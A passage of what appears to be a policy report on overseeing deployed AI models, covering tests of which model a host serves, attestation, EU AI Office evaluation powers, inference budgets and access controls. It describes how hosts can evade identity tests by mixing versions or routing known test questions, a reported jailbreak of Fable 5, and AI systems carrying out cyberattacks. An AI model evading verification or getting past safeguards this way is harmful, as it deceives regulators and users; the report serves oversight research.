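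The same arithmetic gives an idea of how hard Anthropic's routing fault was to detect. If a misrouted request had the same effect as the substitute in this example, a tester would have needed nearly 6 million answers from each source when the fault affected 0.8% of requests, and about 15,000 when it affected 16%.

A regulator who ran this test every day on an honest host would also get about 18 false alarms a year. A stricter significance level would reduce that number but require still more answers.

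### Identity tests in practice

Real tests use more of each answer than a choice between A and B. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, gave two sources the same 25 snippets of Wikipedia text, in five languages, and asked for continuations of up to 50 tokens. They measured the similarity of two continuations by counting the positions at which both had the same token, and then calculated

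difference = average similarity within sample 1 + average similarity within sample 2 − 2 × average similarity between the samples

If both samples come from the same model, answers from different sources are about as similar as answers from the same source, and the result is close to zero. To check whether a larger result could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate the result each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a result at least as large as the original, the tester concludes that the sources differ.

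With about ten answers per prompt, or 250 from each source, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed models and models with a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text). It detected a complete swap to another model nearly every time, but only about three times in four for some pairs within Meta's Llama family. It also usually detected a small amount of fine-tuning, even when the new training data was unrelated to the test prompts.

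Gao and colleagues then tried the test on companies selling access to four Llama models in summer 2024. Because Meta had published the weights, the researchers could generate trustworthy answers for comparison. Each audit cost less than $1, and 11 of the 31 services differed from Meta's weights. A test with a 5% false-positive rate would flag only one or two of 31 services running Meta's weights correctly, so most of the differences were probably real. Some services were further from Meta's weights than an entirely different model would have been. A host can also cause a difference by setting up its software badly, so the results don't prove that anyone was cheating.

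Cai and colleagues tested several methods against hosts that try to avoid detection, with less encouraging results. Asking the model for its name doesn't work well, because an instruction such as "You are LLaMA" in the system prompt often makes another company's model misidentify itself. Comparing answers exactly also fails, because even with random choice switched off, the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the same models. A classifier trained to recognise models by their writing style did no better than chance at separating compressed models from the originals.

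They also ran Gao's test on hosts that mixed original and compressed versions of a model. For larger models, the test's power fell to about 5% when a fifth of the answers came from the compressed version, so it flagged a cheating host no more often than an honest one. For smaller models, its power was below 20% even when every answer came from the compressed version. A host could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

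Log probabilities, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens, are the best evidence that software can provide of which model is being served. They are very sensitive to small changes in the weights. But the host has to release the scores, and the tester needs a copy of the real model to compare them with. In March 2025, OpenAI's API provided scores for up to 20 tokens at each position, while Anthropic's provided none.

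Newer tests are cheaper and cover current models. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) study relays, companies that resell access to many developers' models through one interface. They ask a model to pick at random from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models favour different options, so the pattern of choices can be used to identify the model. With five such questions and 250 requests, the test had high detection rates for all 240 ways of substituting one of the 16 models for another. They estimated the cost of an audit for four models, and it ranged from 0.3 to 4.8 cents.

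At those prices, the 150,000 requests in the example above would cost only about $2 to $29. Time and secrecy are bigger obstacles. Ansari reports that Anthropic limits its lowest tier of API customers to 50 requests a minute, so the test would take 50 hours of continuous requests. A host would have plenty of opportunity to notice 150,000 nearly identical questions and treat them differently.

Failures in the relay test are also hard to interpret, because changing the system prompt or other settings made some models fail even though the model itself was the same. Miao and colleagues therefore describe their method as a test of behaviour that can't verify the weights. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used Gao's test on three unofficial resellers and found that the answers one of them sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed from the official ones. It warns that even a pass doesn't prove faithful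 service, because the result covers only the sampled questions. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) addresses the related problem of checking whether customers received the reasoning effort they paid for.

All the identity tests need a trustworthy source of answers for comparison. Anyone with enough hardware can get these from an open-weight model by running it themselves. For a closed model such as Claude, the usual comparison is the developer's own service, so a test can catch a dishonest reseller but can't check the developer. An outsider may detect a change by comparing the developer's current answers with earlier ones. But to show that the product still matches the model in a regulator's file, someone would have to keep a reference copy under independent control, or at least a large sample of answers from it. The AI Office can demand access to a model, so it is better placed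 than a member of the public to arrange this.

### Evidence from hardware and cryptography

Attestation would let a customer check the server instead of guessing from its answers. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor that the machine's owner can't secretly read or alter. When the server starts, the hardware computes hashes of the software and weights it loads and signs them with a key that the chip's manufacturer can vouch for. The customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with published ones. The developer can publish a hash of its weights without revealing the weights.

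Attestation of the server doesn't by itself show that a particular answer came from those weights. A certificate for each answer would link it to the input, the weights and the attested server. Zero-knowledge proofs offer similar assurance through mathematics, without requiring trust in the chip's manufacturer. The host commits in advance to a particular set of weights, then supplies a proof with each answer that those weights produced it. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or the user's question.

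| Method | What it proves | Cost | Readiness, according to Ansari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server attestation | Which software and weights the server loaded | About 3% less output on a busy server; up to 16% longer wait for the first token | Two to three years |
| Certificate for each answer | Which weights and input produced the answer, and on what kind of server | Unknown, since no major vendor sells it | Five to ten years |
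| Zero-knowledge proof | That the committed weights produced the answer | Computation orders of magnitude beyond what is commercially viable for the largest models | Five to ten years |

Cai and colleagues measured the overhead of attestation using a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100, so their figures may not hold for a large model spread over many chips. Google already rents out servers with attestation, and Nvidia supports it on its recent chips. But when Ansari checked the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon in May 2026, he found that none of them offered it to customers of their model APIs. He concludes that the obstacle is the companies' product decisions.

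Anthropic and Google sign some of the hidden reasoning their models produce. When a customer's program sends the reasoning back in a later request, the signature lets the company check that nobody has altered it. An outsider can't use these signatures to verify which weights were running.

Attestation would have helped more with GPT-4o than with Anthropic's compiler bug. A new hash on April 24 would have immediately shown everyone that GPT-4o's weights had changed, though not that the new model was sycophantic. Attestation could have missed the compiler bug, because the server had loaded the intended weights and software, and the bug was in that software. It would also miss changes to the system prompt, router and filters unless the company included them in what the hardware measures. The same hardware can hide conversations from the company running the model, which makes it harder to monitor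 use.

### How ready the tools are

These methods are among the twenty mechanisms that Ansari assessed in September 2026 for governing models in use. Six of the twenty are for monitoring, seven for verification and seven for enforcement. He drew on academic papers and the four companies' documentation, and used the same readiness scale as in his study of hardware. He rated only one mechanism, measuring the energy use of individual requests, as speculative.

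The fifteen mechanisms count as deployable because they have commercial versions, which is an easy standard to meet. Reports of capability tests qualify, although a regulator would have to take the company's word for the results. OpenAI's platform for running such tests, which was part of the evidence, was due to close on November 30, 2026.

Ansari then asked how well each of the twenty mechanisms would work against twelve kinds of adversary, combining three levels of capability with four roles: developer, deployer, user, and someone who retrains the model. Thirteen mechanisms are adequate against a user with few resources, but none is adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. Seventeen fail completely against such a deployer, and the other three (server attestation, signed reasoning and tool calls, and rate limits) offer partial protection.

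His analysis also gives a reason for identity checks. Someone who retrains a model can often teach it to get around safeguards that depend on its own behaviour, but attestation would still show that the weights had changed.

The ratings are mostly Ansari's judgement. A second rater independently scored the readiness of seven of the twenty mechanisms and agreed on five. On the other two, including signed reasoning and tool calls, the second rater was one step more pessimistic. A standard measure of agreement was 0.74, where 1 is perfect, or 0.53 if every disagreement counts equally, but seven items are too few for a precise estimate. This check covered only readiness, so the ratings against adversaries rest on Ansari's reading of the evidence. A second rater would probably agree with the result for state-level deployers, because a government that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have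 to use any company's logs, filters or account checks.

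## Testing a model as its users meet it

A regulator that knows which model is running still has to find out what the model can do. It may want to know, for example, whether an AI product could help a criminal break into a company's network. To test this, someone has to give the product tasks and look at the results, and what they learn depends on how much of the system they can reach.

### What each level of access can show

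The simplest approach is to open an ordinary account and send the product test questions. The tester then gets the whole product, including its system prompt, router and filters, so the answers are good evidence of what users receive. If the product refuses, though, the tester often can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or a safeguard stopped it. Testing can also distort the results, because if a tester spends a week asking for attack code, the company will probably treat the account as higher risk and refuse its requests more often.

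Testers can measure a model's skill more directly by turning off its filters. If the model completes 30 of 50 hacking tasks without filters and only one with them, the first result shows roughly what an attacker could do by getting around the filters, and the difference shows how well the filters worked on those tasks. The model may still refuse some tasks without filters, because developers also train models to turn down dangerous requests. Testers therefore sometimes ask for a version without that training. That version has different weights from the public one, so someone has to judge how far its results apply to the public model.

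Access to the model's hidden reasoning can help explain a failure. A model that found the weak point but ran out of time is closer to success than one that never understood the task, but both might give the same final answer, as might a model that deliberately held back. However, written reasoning isn't a reliable account of how a model reached its answer. Caparelli Piochi points to experiments in which the reasoning didn't match the factors that determined the output. A tester with deeper access can also study the model's internal states (the numbers it computes while processing text) and alter them to see how its behaviour changes. This requires specialists, and the methods are still imperfect.

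Testers have the most freedom when they have a copy of the weights. They can run thousands of attempts without the developer watching, and can retrain the model so that it stops refusing. But the weights alone reveal little about the product, large models run on expensive machines, and testers would have to protect the copy from theft.

Access to the hosting infrastructure is the best way to find out which version, settings and filters handle real traffic. Even with that access, faults can be hard to find, as Anthropic's engineers learned from the misrouted Sonnet 4 requests in 2025. An inspector can also learn little from server records about what the model can do, and so would still need to test it.

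### What the EU can demand

EU law allows the AI Office to obtain all of these kinds of access, though the office normally starts with questions. The Commission can request documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model (European Commission, *Article 91*). A provider can be fined for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) applies the Act's usual maximum of 3% of turnover to both offences, whereas *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million.

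The next step is an evaluation, in which the AI Office tests the model or has experts do it. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the office to check whether a provider is meeting its obligations if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The office can also investigate EU-wide risks from the most advanced models, particularly after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about internal testing and safeguards before requesting access.

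Article 92 itself mentions only APIs, source code and "further appropriate technical means and tools". The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on July 20, less than two weeks before the enforcement powers took effect. Article 2 of the regulation says that access may include:

- the API and internal access
- source code and model weights
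- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while interacting with the model
- every level of access that the provider gives its own employees

The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission can't demand the weights just because the list includes them. The provider must not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation. A provider that left its filters on during a test of the model's underlying skill would probably break this rule.

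The Commission can also specify how fast the model must respond and how many requests it must handle, which is important for testing agents. If a tester sets 50 tasks and allows 100 attempts at each, and each attempt takes 200 calls to the model, the test requires a million calls. That would take two weeks at the 50 requests a minute that Anthropic allows its lowest tier of API customers.

Under the same article, the Commission can require the provider to disable any logging that could record the Commission's tests, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A provider that saw the test questions could train its model to do well on them, or work out what the regulator suspected. But disabling the logs removes a record that could settle a later dispute over what the model did, so the Commission's testers would need to keep their own careful records.

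The Commission can choose outside experts through an open call, from a standing list or directly from the scientific panel. When it assesses their independence, it must consider any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, along with shared ownership, staff or resources. This could be awkward, because much experience in testing frontier models comes from working for the companies that make them. The regulation doesn't automatically exclude people with such contracts, but the provider can object to an expert it considers unsuitable. Christoph says there are very few qualified independent evaluators.

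### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. The date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. That date is consistent with Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which reported on August 26 that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week.

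The Commission has not published a list of recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests, but that others had not because the Commission was already in close contact with them. Cornelißen, citing the news agency Agence Europe, similarly reports that the requests went mainly to companies outside the informal talks. He puts the number of recipients at more than 30, but Euractiv uses that figure only for the companies that received questions about copyright, so fewer may have had to answer questions about safety.

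In its safety questions, the Commission asked developers how they protect models from theft by people or by AI, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with the resulting recommendations. The copyright requests went to developers that had not published the required summary of training data or had ignored informal questions. According to Mätzler, providers of systemic-risk models also had to answer questions about their duties to test models and reduce risks.

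The document was titled "Simple request for information". Euractiv explains that if a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request, and the company then risks a fine for not answering.

In mid-September it was unclear whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a formal request. By October 9 the Commission had demanded information from both after their AI systems carried out cyberattacks, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). It had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites a Euronews report. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers incidents during a developer's own testing.

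In November the Commission followed up by asking the two companies how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and what they had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it was "currently assessing" the replies on December 6 and that formal investigations could open that month.

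All of this evidence comes from the companies' own accounts. Cornelißen reports that by September 10 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. This testing seems to have been separate from Article 92, which gives the power to evaluate models to the AI Office and the experts the Commission appoints.

The main constraint may be a shortage of staff. The unit with these powers had 36 people just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). They have to read all the providers' replies and plan and run any tests. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. He adds that the Commission team enforcing the EU's law on online platforms started with more people and with years of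 experience in competition cases. The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, but one adviser won't make up for a shortage of evaluators.

### Testing by agreement

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute, both government bodies, test models under voluntary agreements, so they depend on developers' cooperation. In August 2024, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US center, then under a different name, access to major new models before and after release.

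Neither government set up its institute with a power like the one in Article 92. A developer can therefore decide which version to share, for how long and with which filters removed, and it can stop sharing if it dislikes the results. But developers that cooperate can give testers access before release, when problems are easiest to fix. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) points out that the AI Act requires oversight only once a model is on the EU market. A developer may, however, have to notify the Commission earlier.

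The two approaches could support each other, because an institute with years of practice knows which tests work and the AI Office can insist on access if a developer withholds it. Both institutes' governments and the EU belong to an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, which according to Christoph is developing shared testing methods and documentation standards. Shared methods would let one regulator repeat another's test if the developer gave both the same access.

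### Why a test result goes out of date

A pre-release test measures a model's weights with a particular inference budget, set of tools and set of filters, any of which can change the next day. For example, when Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, and when it retrained Fable 5's biology classifier, earlier test results no longer described the product, even though the weights had not changed.

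Tools can make an even bigger difference. Caparelli Piochi describes a hypothetical cybersecurity agent built on a model whose training computation falls below the legal threshold. Tested alone with a standard budget, the model scores too low to count as dangerous. The deployed agent can also run code and search the web, so it lists a target's possible weak points, tries attacks on them and looks up newly published vulnerabilities. Such an agent could become more dangerous when somebody publishes a new flaw, even if its developer changes nothing.

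Users of the same product can also get very different amounts of inference, depending on what they pay. Ord notes that OpenAI charges ten times as much for the version of its models that uses the most inference. A regulator who tests the models on the cheap subscription may learn little about what they can do on the expensive one.

### From one attempt to a hundred

Repeated attempts are the simplest way to spend a larger budget. If a model solves a task in a proportion *p* of independent attempts, its chance of solving the task at least once in *n* attempts is

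1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a model solves a task 2% of the time, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.98^10, or 82%, so it has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once. With 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to 87%. The table gives this chance for the same task, an easier one and a harder one.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
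|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A tester who tried the 2% task ten times would most likely see no successes and might conclude that the model can't do it. Even 100 failures in a row would only support 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3%. A tester who tried the 0.1% task 100 times would have about a 90% chance of seeing no successes, but an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would probably succeed at least once. Once a model is public, users will make far more attempts than any tester did.

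The formula holds only if the attempts are independent and the success rate is for a single task. An average over many tasks can be misleading. Suppose a model succeeds in 2% of its attempts at 50 tasks. If it has a 2% chance on every task, 100 attempts at each would solve about 43 of them. If it always solves one task and never solves the other 49, more attempts won't solve any others. A useful test report would therefore give the success rate for each task and the number of attempts.

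Extra attempts also help much less when someone can't recognise a success. A hacker knows immediately when a stolen password works, whereas someone trying to make a toxin might have to test each set of instructions in a laboratory. Ord similarly expects extra inference to help most when a solution can be checked objectively, as in some mathematics and programming, or when the task has many steps.

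### How far a larger budget can go

A model can also use its computing budget to reason for longer, or to search through many partial solutions and develop the best ones. Ord cites a 2023 Epoch AI estimate that a tenfold increase in inference can improve performance as much as a three- to tenfold increase in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. The gains often level off once inference has grown by a few factors of ten.

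More recent results support this. Caparelli Piochi cites research in which smaller models that reasoned for longer outperformed models 14 times their size running at standard settings. The smaller models have an advantage, since they can write about 14 times as many tokens with the same computation. He also gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 after about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training, roughly a third of the EU threshold.

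Models can also make use of more inference than before. Ord reports that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. These models and the exact exchange rates between training and inference are now well out of date, so a regulator would need new measurements for each new family of models.

Ord argues that this weakens rules based on training computation. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference to perform like one trained with 10^27. That thousandfold difference in training is consistent with the Epoch estimate, under which four tenfold increases in inference would be worth between 81 and 10,000 times as much training. The smaller model would be below the thresholds in the EU, California and New York, and the larger one would be above all three. But the example assumes that the gains continue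 through all four increases, which is uncertain given Epoch's finding about levelling off.

Cost limits the risk in everyday use, because few customers would pay thousands of times the normal price for an answer. But someone might pay that much for a single dangerous result, such as information needed to obtain a biological weapon. Ord thinks people could use perhaps 100,000 times the usual budget for a few important tasks long before they could do so for every task.

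He doesn't recommend abandoning the thresholds. Models with a lot of training benefit from extra inference too, so the most capable systems will probably still exceed them. He discusses adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models trained specifically to use a lot of inference, but this would make the rules more complicated. A regulator could instead classify models by what they can do in tests with a generous inference budget. That would be possible in the EU but not under California's SB 53.

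### Declaring the budget

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can follow to meet their duties under the Act, already requires them to consider inference when they assess the most advanced models. Caparelli Piochi's 2026 proposal would make this more specific. Developers would declare the largest reasoning budget that anyone can set for a single call and run their dangerous-capability tests at that maximum as well as at lower budgets. For high-risk uses, they would also keep the full reasoning and show it to auditors on request. He suggests putting these requirements in technical annexes to the code and having national testing institutes update their procedures to match.

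The proposal seems practical, because developers already set limits on reasoning and meter how much of it customers use. Its main gap is that it defines the budget per call. A limit on each call doesn't stop a customer from making 100 calls, which would turn a 2% chance per call into an 87% chance overall, and an agent may make hundreds during one task. A declaration would be more useful to a tester if it also covered the total budget for a task, including repeated attempts and any agents working in parallel.

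Caparelli Piochi acknowledges other limits. A declared maximum is meaningful only if the provider controls the machines. For open-weight models, he suggests that developers disclose the information in the document published with the model, but they can't hold users to it. His proposal also doesn't cover distillation, since a student model can inherit a larger model's abilities without extra inference. Stored reasoning is useful to an auditor only as far as it reflects how the model reached its answer.

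### Which configurations to test

Regulators can't test every configuration of a model. Five reasoning settings, four sets of tools and three filter settings make 60 combinations for one version. For GPT-4o, the original version and the five major updates of its first year would bring the total to 360. Making 100 attempts at each of 50 tasks in every configuration would take 1.8 million attempts for a single product. A unit of 36 people could not design, run and interpret so many tests.

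Testing two configurations would answer most of the important questions. One is the model with its maximum budget, good tools and no filters, which gives the best estimate of what it can do. The other is the product as most people use it, which shows whether the safeguards work. OpenAI divided its tests of GPT-5.6 in a similar way. Testing a few more configurations, chosen at random, would help catch safeguards that work at the usual settings but fail at others.

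A test can prove that a model is able to do something, but even many failed attempts don't prove that it can't, because customers may build better tools than the testers had or find a way of asking that nobody tried. The result at maximum budget is therefore a minimum estimate of what the model can do, and a regulator should leave some margin when using it to decide which safeguards are necessary.

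Regulators could also limit the work by repeating tests only after certain changes, such as new weights, a higher maximum budget, a powerful new tool or a looser filter. They would usually not need to retest after a developer added to the list of blocked topics, unless users complained. Developers would have to report the changes that call for new tests, and the identity tests described earlier might reveal some unreported ones.

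Developers will have to run most of the tests, so the regulator's main job is to check their results. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups and supporters including the AI researcher Stuart Russell urge the EU to build the capacity to do this. They argue that the most demanding duties currently depend on companies' own declarations, including those about computation and test results. They also call on the EU to follow its information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, stronger measures.

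Checking a sample of test results can be effective. Suppose a developer reports 200 results and 20 of them are wrong. A regulator that repeated 20 of the tests, chosen at random, would have about an 89% chance of including at least one with a wrong result. But the regulator can only repeat a test if it can recreate the conditions. The developer would need to keep the tested weights, system prompt, tools and filters, and record the reasoning budget and number of attempts. Otherwise, a different result might only mean that the product had changed since the first test.

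## Deciding who may offer and use a model

Tests may suggest that a model is safe for some people to use but not for everyone. Claude Mythos 5, for example, can help a hospital's security team find weak points in its network, and could help a criminal do the same. A company that serves a model on its own computers can turn people away, because every request comes through an account. Neither the EU nor the United States generally requires a licence to offer a model to the public, so companies make most decisions about access. China, by contrast, reviews public AI services before they launch.

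### The ordinary controls

The table lists the main ways to limit access. A regulator can impose the requirements in the third column only if a law gives it the power.

| Control | Who decides | What a regulator can require | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Developer or host; deployer for its own users | A minimum standard of proof | Name or company details, and the date and result of the check |
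| Usage tier or rate limit | Developer or host | A cap, or a list of customers above a certain volume | Requests and tokens per account |
| Regional limit | Developer or host, sometimes under a government order | Exclusion of a country or of companies owned there | Internet address, billing country, ownership papers |
| Age check | The company that runs the app | A check, or stricter settings for minors | Stated or estimated age |
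| Vetted-user programme | Developer, sometimes with government approval | Approval of each user, or conditions of use | Application, decision and contract |

Many accounts require little more than an email address and a payment card. Since April 2025, OpenAI has asked API customers to verify their organisation with a government ID before they can use some of its models. One ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days, which makes it harder to open accounts in bulk. Even a thorough check identifies only the direct customer, which may be a bank or a reseller.

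Rate limits mostly exist to share capacity among users. The limit on Anthropic's lowest API tier, fifty requests a minute, still allows 72,000 a day. Subscriptions also have limits. In early July 2026, customers on several Claude plans could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and after July 7 they had to buy credits, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). For a regulator, the usage counts behind a limit are probably more useful than the limit itself, because they can identify the heaviest users without anyone reading their conversations.

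Regional limits usually depend on internet addresses, phone numbers and billing details, which show where a customer appears to be. In September 2025 Anthropic also excluded companies more than half owned by firms from places it doesn't serve, such as China, wherever those companies operate. To enforce that rule, Anthropic has to know who owns each customer. Governments can also prompt regional limits, as in 2023, when OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after the country's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data.

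Age checks can be less intrusive. OpenAI estimates age from how someone uses ChatGPT, and adults it mistakes for minors can prove their age. California's Digital Age Assurance Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires the maker of a phone's operating system to ask for the owner's age during setup and pass an age range to apps, so the app's developer never handles an identity document. A parent can still enter the wrong age or hand their own phone to a child.

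### The restricted release of Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic released Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, alongside the public version, Fable 5. The first users of Mythos 5 were partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that the US government and approved biology researchers also had access. Customers had to accept that Anthropic would keep all their traffic for 30 days. Both models cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so only vetting kept ordinary customers from using Mythos 5. In its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic said it planned to admit more users through a broader trusted access programme.

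Three days later, on June 12, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic criticised the order but said it would comply. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order.

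The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it cut off all users of both models, including American citizens, even though the order was aimed at foreigners. A billing address or phone number can suggest where somebody lives, but neither reveals citizenship. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they now need internal controls for checking users' nationality.

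The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration. If those results are right, barring foreigners from Fable 5 did little to keep these particular findings from them. The government may have worried that the same technique would unlock more dangerous abilities, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic says the technique did not expose any.

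On June 26 the US government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, according to *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026). *US clears limited return of Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model* (Nordqvist, 2026) put the number at more than 100 companies and institutions that operate or defend critical infrastructure, many of them Fortune 500 firms. The administration had not publicly explained how it was choosing them. Officials can review 100 organisations one at a time, but a large company may have thousands of employees, some of them foreign nationals, so approving the company doesn't settle which of its employees may use the model.

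The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days some users complained about these blocked requests and about refusals of basic biology questions.

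Anthropic also promised the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. It would notify officials of serious jailbreaks (ways around the safeguards), show them its threat reports before publication, and set aside computing power for government tests. No statute sets these terms. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process with the same rules for every frontier developer. That seems reasonable, because a competitor could not have worked out from the June events what it would take to get its own model approved.

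Later versions have kept the restricted tier. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* limits access to organisations that have passed one of its verification programmes. On November 30 the company opened the model to verified security teams in the US public sector through AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud for government work (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities*, 2026). A regulator could compare the short list of named organisations in such a programme with the logs of what they did.

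### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, control who may offer a model. Before launching a public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people, a company must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, this requirement covers most public chatbots.

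In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued technical guidance on what to test, and a similar national standard took effect in November 2025. Under the guidance, a company must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and test the model on at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a model that refuses almost everything.

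By official counts, 302 services had completed filing by the end of 2024 and more than 700 by the end of 2025, so the regulator cleared an average of more than one a day during 2025. An app that calls a filed model through an API goes through a simpler registration with the provincial authorities. It must display the model's name and filing number, which lets the public link the product to a file at the regulator. The number can't prove that the filed weights are still running, so the regulator would need the identity tests described earlier to check.

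Much of the assessment concerns political and other prohibited content, so passing it is weak evidence about whether a model could help someone break into a network. The measures also exempt organisations that don't offer their service to the public in China. Someone abroad who downloads a Chinese open-weight model is therefore not covered.

### Identity checks on cloud customers

The United States has tried to regulate access through the companies that rent out computers. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks. Under a broader rule on AI exports a year later, cloud companies were expected to ask some customers whether they planned to export the model they were training (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced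 Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion*, 2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, and rescinded most of it in November 2026.

A rule in the Federal Register (2026) of January 15 attaches narrower duties to licences for selling certain advanced chips to China. The buyer must use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures", meaning checks on who its customers are, to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. The licence applicant must also list remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent company is based there. The government gets these names before the chips leave the United States, but afterwards it depends on a company in China to screen people who log in.

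### The chip rule of November 2026

Until November, a Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could often rent them in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, had held since 2009 that its rules didn't cover computing power provided through the cloud, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put China's remote access to foreign computing at the equivalent of 1 million H100 chips in 2026 and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

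The new rule took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence.

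"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s, or 330 of the newer B200s, according to TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers*. The limit applies to all the chips serving such customers in a data centre or group of linked data centres. It also covers indirect access, such as through a reseller that trains a model for a Chinese firm.

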